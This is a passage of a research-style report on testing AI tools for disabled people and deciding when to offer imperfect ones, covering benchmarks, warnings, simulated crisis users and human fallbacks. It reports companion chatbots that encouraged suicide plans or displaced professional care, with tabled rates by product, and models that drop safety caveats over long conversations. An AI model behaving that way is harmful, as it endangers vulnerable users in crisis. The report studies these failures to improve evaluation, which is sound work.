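Pairs stop a model from scoring well by refusing everything. Packets with made-up brand names help with the third row, because a model can't guess a name it has never encountered. A reply that gives the legible part and declines the rest should count as a success.

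Testers can create unanswerable questions by changing existing ones. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) uses UNK-VQA, a collection of nearly 100,000 altered pairs of pictures and questions. The collection's developers replaced or negated words in the question, swapped the picture, masked part of it, or copied and moved part of it. They then labelled each pair as answerable or not, which was needed because masking a corner of a photograph may leave the answer visible.

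The labels also record why a question has no answer. In a sample of 5,000 unanswerable pairs, the picture lacked the necessary information in 22.6%. The other pairs were hard to understand (34.9%), needed outside knowledge (23.4%) or had several plausible answers (19.2%). A new photograph helps only when the picture lacks information, so the test should also check whether the model's request to the user fits the problem. These percentages come from artificial changes to ordinary pictures, and blind people's questions may be unanswerable for different reasons.

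A question with a false premise assumes something untrue, such as "Which shelf is the insulin on?" when the fridge contains none. Each such question needs a matching test in which the premise is true. The tester can also reply "Are you sure?" to both right and wrong answers. A model that rechecks its answers should correct many of the wrong ones and keep nearly all of the right ones. If it changes both equally often, the user can't tell from a change whether the first answer was wrong.

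Tests of live video tools should check whether the model reports a camera problem without being asked. VIABench includes moments when something covers the lens or the picture is otherwise abnormal. GPT-5 scored 25.7 out of 100 for warning about a covered lens and 42.9 for other abnormal pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.1 and 63.6. Newer models may do better, but these scores are low for a fault that a blind user can't see and could usually fix quickly.

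Caveats can also disappear during a long conversation. A tester could start with a label with an unreadable dose, check that the model reports this, talk about something else for 30 turns, and then ask, "So how many do I take?" The model passes if it still declines to give a number. The tester should repeat the question at several points, since a single score for the whole conversation wouldn't show when the caveat was lost.

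There seems to be no published benchmark for this. VERA-MH comes closest, because it marks down chatbots that don't remind a user at risk that they are AI and have limits. But it gives one rating for a conversation of at most 20 turns. Hengesbach and Winters' therapist character became dangerous only after about 50 messages, so a 20-turn test might have missed the problem.

### Testing a warning

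Researchers test a warning by randomly assigning people to use the tool with or without it, then counting the right and wrong answers each group accepts. In this invented example, the tool is right 80 times in 100. The last column shows a blanket warning that makes people reject the same share of right answers as wrong ones.

| Answers per 100 | No warning | Selective warning | Blanket warning |
|---|---|---|---|
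| Right and accepted | 76 | 72 | 66 |
| Right but rejected | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong but accepted | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| All accepted | 90 | 78 | 78 |

With the selective warning, users miss 8 fewer errors but reject 4 more right answers. This reduces total harm if missing an error does more than half as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

A fall in trust doesn't show that a warning works. Both warnings reduce the number of accepted answers from 90 to 78, so a survey might show the same drop in average trust for each. But the blanket warning prevents only two unnoticed errors and makes people reject ten more right answers.

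The result also depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the selective warning again lowers people's acceptance of right answers from 95% to 90%, and of wrong answers from 70% to 30%. If the tool is right 95 times in 100, the warning prevents only 2 unnoticed errors and causes nearly 5 more rejections of right answers. Researchers often add extra errors to an experiment to have enough to measure, so they need to recalculate the result for the tool's real error rate. People who keep meeting errors in the experiment may also become more alert than they would be at home.

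He and colleagues' experiment on explanation scores included a control that other researchers could copy. One group saw an explanation with no score, and another saw an explanation with a random score. If random scores had helped as much as real ones, the benefit would have come from making people stop and think. Real scores helped more than random ones, and the best one also cut the rate of wrongly rejected answers by 5.3 percentage points.

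The study has two weaknesses as a test for blind users. The researchers hid the pictures from online participants instead of recruiting blind people, who have their own ways of checking and can often touch the object. The researchers also left out "unsure" responses when they calculated accuracy. For a blind person, "unsure" may be the best outcome, because it can lead to a second photograph or a phone call, but it may also mean giving up on a correct answer. Researchers should report "unsure" responses separately for right and wrong answers, and record what people did next.

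Testers should also study a warning for much longer than a single session, because people may listen to it carefully on the first day and ignore it a month later.

### Simulated users in a crisis

Researchers can't responsibly ask someone in a suicidal crisis to try an untested chatbot, so most tests use simulated people. In one such test, VERA-MH, practising clinicians write the personas, a language model plays them, and the finished conversation is assessed against fixed criteria (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025).

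Bentley and colleagues checked whether an AI judge could apply those criteria. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main AI judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

The average is good for an automatic test, but the AI judges' mistakes matter more. When clinicians gave a rating of potentially very harmful, the four judges caught the problem between 77% and 85% of the time. Clinicians also disagreed sharply, most often between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". An AI judge can therefore compare many chatbots cheaply, but clinicians should still read a sample that includes conversations it passed.

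The simulated users were less convincing. Clinicians gave the realism of their communication a median rating of 3 out of 5. The clinicians' ratings of how openly each user disclosed distress matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. Real people can be much harder to interpret. One Ash user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. The safety software missed the code in later messages, but the chatbot recognised it and offered crisis resources.

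*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of real products. It comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Its test, MIRROR-Eval, simulates six people, both when they are thinking about suicide and when they are planning it. Each product was tested in 120 conversations of 20 turns, and GPT-5.4 flagged harmful behaviour such as encouraging a suicide plan or replacing professional care.

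| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still had one of the worst results, which a test of crisis recognition alone would have missed. Averages over the two stages also hide opposite trends. When the simulated users moved from thinking to planning, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%.

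The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for a few marking errors to explain, but smaller differences are less certain. GPT-5.5 and Claude differ by eight conversations out of 120, which could be chance, especially as the 120 are 12 scenarios repeated ten times each. The judge, GPT-5.4, also came from the same company as one of the products. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the paper reports no comparison between GPT-5.4's ratings of conversations and theirs.

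The count also gives every harm the same weight, so inducing shame once adds as much as giving one instruction for a dangerous act. The table omits conversations with only one harmful reply, even though that reply could be the worst of all. Claude and GPT-5.5 each had at least one flagged reply in nearly half of their conversations. The researchers call these isolated misjudgements, but a severity score would let readers check that description.

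A person, rather than a model, can play the user. Sobowale and Humphrey each acted out two people with depression, which let them respond naturally to whatever the chatbot wrote. They usually mentioned suicide at the end so that it wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation. Ending this way shows whether a chatbot offers help when someone first mentions suicide, but not how it behaves afterwards.

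### Finding participants and protecting them

Some groups are so small that makers may be unable to recruit 300 people. Even the large AFB survey had only 54 deaf or hard-of-hearing caption users and 27 users of communication devices. People within such a group also differ, so someone who types with their eyes and someone who taps pictures may have little in common as users of a speech recogniser. Makers could pool their test data, work with disability organisations in several countries, or collect more trials from each person and correct for the similarity between that person's trials. If the sample is still small, they should claim less. For example, 54 independent trials without an error support a claim that the error rate is under 6%, but not that it is under 1%.

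Sighted people can stand in for blind people in parts of a test. Kim and colleagues used 25 sighted annotators for most of their scoring, because they thought gathering blind people's reactions on real streets would be unsafe and hard to scale. The annotators could check whether an obstacle was really on the left, but they couldn't judge how frightening a description would be to someone about to walk past it, so the researchers replaced their earlier questions about fear with checks for hazards and invented details. That was sensible, but the final scores no longer measure fear, which the researchers had thought worth asking blind people about.

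It is reasonable for sighted people to establish what a picture contains, and for blind people to decide which errors matter and whether the tool's answer is usable. The only way to find out how many errors blind people would catch is to watch them use the tool. Similarly, hearing people can check a transcript for errors, but they can't establish what a deaf reader would understand from it.

Researchers should pay participants properly for their time and expertise. Garg and colleagues paid $20 for a survey of about ten minutes and recruited partly through two national organisations of blind people. Payment also attracts fraud, and the researchers removed 11 of 97 responses after checking for duplicates, poor quality and invalid email addresses. Screening has to be accessible, since a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots could also exclude blind participants. Some participants may need to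 know the amount in advance, in case it affects their benefits.

Photographs and recordings need more than a general consent form. A picture of a medicine packet may include a name and address, and a recording of someone's speech may include a relative who never agreed to take part. Blind participants can't easily check the background of their pictures, so someone they trust should be able to review them before the researchers keep them. People with intellectual disabilities may need a consent form in plain language and a supporter of their choice. Everyone needs an easy way to withdraw.

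Researchers can remove much of the physical danger from these tests. To test label reading, they can put labels with known doses on empty boxes, so there is no medicine to take. To test street directions, they can start with recorded video and then move to a closed course, with a trained guide beside the participant.

Studies of how a chatbot handles a crisis need more caution. A developer could begin with simulated users, then have clinicians play patients, and then run a supervised trial with people who are not in crisis. The trial would need a clinician on call and a rule for when to stop. Reading such conversations can be distressing, and Bentley and colleagues made mental health support available to their clinicians. None of these stages shows how the chatbot responds to people who are actually in crisis, so some of the evidence has to come after release.

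### Monitoring and retesting

Users don't complain about errors they don't notice, so a maker also needs to check a random sample of ordinary uses, with the users' permission. The audit of the app Ash included only people who had agreed to share their data for research, and they may trust the app more than other users do.

Checking also takes a lot of clinicians' time. In the first half of the Ash audit, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the AI judge had flagged in at least one of four runs, unless the safety software had already caught it. So many were false alarms that the researchers raised the threshold to three runs for the second half. They had some evidence that this was safe, because 318 conversations flagged only once or twice in the first half had included no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate for such conversations is still about 0.9%.

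When the model changes, the maker should run the old and new versions on the same inputs and examine every answer that has become wrong. Suppose the new model corrects 30 errors in 1,000 photographs and introduces 10. Accuracy has risen by two percentage points, but if all ten new errors are misread doses, the update has made the tool more dangerous.

The retest should use the whole product, because the app's instructions and safety software affect the answers. When Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with general chatbots, they tested every model, including Ash's, without its product's safeguards. That was a fair way to compare the models, but it doesn't show how safe each product is. Liao and colleagues tested public products, which is closer to what users get, but companion apps can change without a public version number, so the results describe the products as they were from May to July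 2026.

Old tests also stop being informative. Nearly every model that Stamatis and colleagues tried scored close to 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests on which GPT-4 had once scored 89%. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not. Li and colleagues kept 1,282 of their questions in reserve, and an app maker could do the same with photographs. To detect unannounced updates to its supplier's model, the maker could run a small, fixed set of those photographs every day and retest fully when the answers change.

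## When should an imperfect tool be offered?

An imperfect tool is worth offering for a task if it leaves people better off than whatever they would otherwise use, after counting the errors they don't notice. By that standard, the same image describer can be worth offering for choosing a shirt but too dangerous for reading a dose. The comparison changes if an institution uses the tool as a reason to take away a better alternative.

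### The case for offering tools early

People who favour early release say that human help isn't always available or welcome. Be My Eyes' *How AI and Humans Are Transforming Accessibility* (2025) says that the company's AI answers in seconds at any hour, and that people can use it without explaining themselves or making small talk. One woman told the company that she preferred not to call a volunteer when her kitchen was messy. If Be My Eyes had waited for an error-free model, she would still have to choose between showing a stranger her kitchen and going without help.

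For many people, the alternative to an imperfect tool is a long wait. Access to Work, a UK government scheme, pays for interpreters, support workers and equipment for disabled people in work. Applications took an average of 109 days to process in November 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Processing delays and backlogs in Access to Work affect job security*. Someone whose interpreter money has run out may get some use from even bad automatic captions while they wait.

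*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8% of participants in the AFB survey used AI for mental health support. They liked its anonymity and constant availability but noted "canned" replies and a risk to people with more complex conditions. Trials have found modest short-term benefits for some adults, and someone on a waiting list may reasonably want even a modest benefit.

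Some disabled people also use AI for work they can check themselves. In *A thinking partner* (2026), a blog post from Defra, the UK's environment department, a civil servant describes using Microsoft's Copilot as assistive technology for writing, memory and organisation. They often know what to say but produce a first version that is too long or in the wrong order. Someone in that position can usually tell when a redraft has changed the meaning, so delaying the tool until it made fewer errors would deprive them of a lot of help for little added protection.

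Others use AI coding tools to build accessible versions of software for themselves. Eggert, an accessibility specialist, is sceptical of language models but supports these people without reservation in *Band-aid accessibility*. He writes that years of asking developers to fix their products have led to nothing.

### Privacy depends on where the picture goes

Supporters of early release also argue that AI spares people from showing private papers to a helper. Hanuschock and Silverman asked users of AI descriptions whether they would prefer AI or a human reader for sensitive text. If the tool didn't save or share the images, 60% preferred AI, regardless of disability. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users preferred AI.

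Privacy is therefore a good argument for a tool that keeps pictures on the phone or deletes them at once, and a much weaker one for a tool that sends them elsewhere. Be My AI is closer to the second kind, because Be My Eyes sends the pictures to OpenAI for processing and keeps the descriptions for 30 days by default. A model that ran entirely on the phone would avoid this, but it would have to be small, and smaller models tend to be less accurate.

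In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Privacy Concerns*, 55% of all participants thought AI was less private than working with humans, and only 16% thought it was more private. When technical support involved something like an account number, 75% of disabled participants wanted help from a person.

### The case for restraint

Someone who downloads an app and tries it on a tin of soup has chosen to take a risk. People who urge restraint worry more about those who ask for human help and get software instead.

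The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) describes one such person, D.K., a deaf woman who worked for the software company Intuit. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning to understand customers on the phone, and Intuit refused, leaving her with automatic captions. Other software scored how closely she followed her scripts, but it misrecognized her speech because of her deaf accent and gave her lower scores.

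In 2024 D.K. applied for a promotion and asked for human captioning for a recorded video interview. According to her account, published by the ACLU of Florida, Intuit replied that the interview software had built-in subtitles. These didn't cover everything, so she relied on her browser's captions, which were "full of errors". She didn't get the job, and the feedback she received included advice to "practice active listening". These are allegations, but they show how the mistakes of a tool chosen by an employer can harm an employee.

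Another reason for restraint is that an imperfect tool may displace the alternatives over time. Once a cheap AI tool exists, an institution may cut human services or stop making its websites accessible, and older, more predictable tools may lose support. Even people who never wanted the AI tool would then be worse off.

### Has AI replaced human help?

The clearest documented case is the US eating disorders helpline. In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association told its five helpline staff that it would lay them off in June, with "a transition to Tessa", its chatbot, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. The staff had formally announced a union days earlier. The association told Fortune (2023) that its reasons included legal liability and waits of a week or more, but a helpline worker called the decision "union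 busting". The chatbot was no substitute for the helpline, and the association took it offline less than a week after announcing the plan, according to Morris (2023) in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*.

*Access to Work* (2026), by the UK deaf charity RNID and the campaign group DeafATW, is based on a survey of 358 deaf and deafblind people and people with hearing loss. In some cases, the Access to Work scheme offered AI captions as a cheaper substitute for a human captioner or notetaker, though RNID doesn't say how many. Overall, 8% said the scheme had offered them equipment or support that they hadn't asked for and didn't suit their needs, but this includes things other than AI.

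For many people whose main language is British Sign Language (BSL), written English is a second language, so even perfect captions may be the wrong kind of help. One BSL user in the survey took a training course with speech-to-text software instead of an interpreter. She barely passed, and her employer passed her over and promoted a colleague she had managed.

Foot's *Disabled people are told AI bots can replace support workers* reports a case outside the deaf community. Claire Glasman, a campaigner with cerebral palsy, has had funding since 2016 for a support worker for 32 hours a week. She told a parliamentary committee that during her assessment call she was told AI could replace this worker. The department apologised for the delay in her case, but its published reply didn't address the remark about AI.

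These cases can't show how common substitution is, and cost alone explains many cuts. Spending on Access to Work nearly doubled in six years, to £321 million. Big Issue's *Disabled journalist fears ‘secret cuts’ to Access to Work* describes a blind reporter whose support fell from 37 hours a week to eight, and nobody seems to have mentioned AI. Be My Eyes says that calls to its volunteers rose after it added AI. It gives no figures, and growth in users might explain the rise, but there is no sign that the AI displaced volunteers.

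### Has AI delayed accessible websites?

In April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the US Department of Justice postponed a rule requiring state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet WCAG. Its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives larger governments until April 2027 and smaller ones until April 2028. One reason for the delay was that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". The department had set the original dates partly because more technology was available, and now says it overestimated what governments could do with that technology.

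Disabled people have to wait here because officials expected technology to do more of the work than it could, not because AI replaced accessible design. The department accepts that some will need to request accessible documents and wait for them. It argues that the extra year will improve compliance because governments can spend money on repairs instead of lawsuits. But it estimated savings of $2.8 billion over ten years and could not quantify what disabled people would lose. The National Federation of the Blind's *Justice Department Delays Web Accessibility Requirements; Federation Calls for Immediate Reversal* (2026) called the delay outrageous.

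The other fears have less evidence behind them. Eggert worries that companies will neglect accessibility because disabled users can supposedly patch the software themselves, but he doesn't name a company that has done so. SmarterArticles warns that generative AI could sideline predictable tools such as screen readers. That is plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of a screen reader losing support for this reason.

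### Comparing a tool with the alternative

Both sides need the same calculation. If p is the chance that an answer is right, c is the share of wrong answers the user notices, B is the benefit of a right answer and H is the harm of believing a wrong one, then each use is worth on average:

value = p × B − (1 − p) × (1 − c) × H

This leaves out the time lost to errors that the user notices. The alternative needs its own value, because volunteers and pharmacists also make mistakes, and waiting for them has drawbacks.

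Take an invented tool that is right 95% of the time, with a user who notices half of its errors. One unit is the benefit of picking the right shirt:

| | Choosing a shirt | Reading a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a right answer now | 1 | 10 |
| Harm of believing a wrong answer | 2 | 1,000 |
| Value of using the tool | 0.9 | −15.5 |
| Realistic alternative | Guess by touch (70% right) | Ask a pharmacist (99.9% right, but slower) |
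| Value of the alternative | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| Value of doing without | 0 | −5 |

A correct answer from the pharmacist is worth 8 instead of 10 because of the delay. The user does not notice any errors made by touch or by the pharmacist.

The tool is easily the best choice for the shirt, but for the dose, using it is worse than missing the dose. It would have to be right 97.1% of the time to beat a missed dose, and 99.4% to match the pharmacist. If missing the medicine did more than 15.5 units of harm and nobody was available to ask, even the 95% tool would be better than nothing. So "the alternative is nothing" can justify offering an imperfect tool only when it is true and doing nothing would do enough harm.

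Comparing a tool with no help at all is fair only if people had no help before the tool arrived. People who contacted the eating disorders association had a helpline, though it was slow. If the association had closed it and then compared the chatbot with no help, the chatbot would have looked better only because the helpline was gone.

### Offering a tool for some tasks only

Whether to offer an imperfect tool depends on the task, so a maker can offer it for identifying shirts but not for checking medicine doses. Be My Eyes makes this kind of distinction, at least in its written terms. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), users agree to follow the help page's warning about medicines and doses, and not to rely on the AI to check food for allergens or to replace a white cane.

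The advertising is less clear about the limits. On a page about the AI, Be My Eyes promises help with "reading labels" and adds "No more guessing", though it also says that people are available for tougher requests. A maker that excludes a task needs to say so where people decide to use the product, including in the app when someone photographs a medicine packet.

### Keeping a person available

A human fallback can make a tool useful for a task it can't do safely alone. Suppose the tool reads a dose only when the photograph is clear, which happens 80% of the time, and reads 99.8% of those photographs correctly. It sends everyone whose photograph is unclear to the pharmacist. The average value is now 8.6, higher than with the pharmacist alone (7.0), because most people get an answer without waiting. But if the pharmacist stops taking these calls because the tool exists, the other 20% get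 no answer, and the average value drops to 6.2, leaving people worse off than if nobody had released the tool.

That is a strong reason to make human help a condition of release for high-stakes tasks. The help also has to be usable for the task. Be My Eyes urges in its terms that anyone who uses the AI for a forbidden purpose have a human review the result. Yet it tells users in its safety advice not to share information about their medication on calls. This is sensible for privacy, but someone who follows both pieces of advice can't use either the AI or a volunteer to read a dose. They need to ask a pharmacist or someone they trust.

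Human help also varies in quality. D.K. didn't ask for a sign language interpreter at her interview because the ones Intuit had provided couldn't handle complex tax concepts. In the RNID survey, 89% of BSL users who work with interpreters said it was important to have the same ones regularly. An employer that replaces a familiar interpreter with whoever is available on a video line may make the service worse, even though the replacement is also human.

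### Is it paternalistic to protect users?

Disabled people have good reason to object to paternalism (limiting people's choices for their own good), because sighted people don't need permission to read a label, even though they might misread it. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers not censor descriptions or captions without the user's consent. Many users also decide for themselves which tasks to use a tool for. In earlier research by the American Foundation for the Blind, one person praised Be My AI's detail but wouldn't rely on it for crucial tasks.

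John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that we may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, and there is time, we should warn them and let them decide. A blind person who knows that an app misreads one dose in 100, and uses it anyway, has made that decision, but someone who hears a confident guess without knowing that it is a guess has not.

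So the respectful course is usually to tell people the error rate for the task, explain where their pictures go, and let them choose. Makers can seldom give that error rate, because hardly anyone has measured error rates by task for disabled users. Until they do give it, calling a release "informed choice" is an overclaim too. People also have little choice if their employer will provide only automatic captions.

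The argument for leaving the decision to the user is weaker for a child, or for someone in a suicidal crisis whose illness may be affecting their judgement. A diagnosis alone doesn't weaken it for other users.

Some restrictions that look paternalistic protect the company rather than the user. Be My AI won't describe faces for users in Illinois, where a law on biometric data has cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars. The company, Be My Eyes, believes its descriptions are legal but blocks them as a precaution. As a result, blind people in Illinois lose information that blind people elsewhere get.

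### Who should pay for errors?

Under the Be My Eyes terms, users waive all legal claims over the AI's output and release the company from liability for "any harm you suffer", although some countries' consumer laws limit such waivers.

There is a case for this. The app is free to users and depends on contracts with corporate customers. If one use in 10,000 caused $1,000 of harm, the average would be ten cents per use, but a million uses a day would cause $100,000 of harm a day. A free service probably couldn't pay that, and the Illinois example suggests that fear of lawsuits can lead a company to withdraw useful features.

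But the user who suffers the $1,000 loss can't share it with anyone else and can do little to make the model more accurate. The maker can test the tool, change the model or block guesses, but has less reason to do so if errors cost it nothing. It would probably be fair for users to bear the cost of ordinary mistakes, such as those about shirts and soup, and for the maker to pay when it advertised the tool for a task it hadn't tested or hid a failure it knew about. When an employer or public body refuses human help and supplies software instead, it should pay for the resulting harm, because it made that choice and kept the savings.

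### Deciding with disabled people's organisations

RNID wants public bodies to explore technology in partnership with deaf people and their organisations. In 2026, RNID and its partners began a project, partly funded by the government and the NHS, in which BSL users discuss the future of AI translation into BSL.

Consulting a disability organisation doesn't guarantee that it will influence the decision. Before the Department of Justice delayed its web rule, one such organisation told the government that the original deadlines were already a compromise, reached after 14 years of consideration. The department wasn't persuaded, and invited public comments only after the delay took effect. An organisation would have more power if a public body needed its agreement before replacing a human service. They could, for example, agree in advance on the error rate the software must achieve.

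Organisations have a weaker claim to decide what individuals use at home, because their members want different things. In the AFB survey, 36% of disabled participants put privacy ahead of the independence and efficiency that AI offers. A disability organisation can reasonably oppose replacing interpreters with captions while leaving its members free to try any captioning app.
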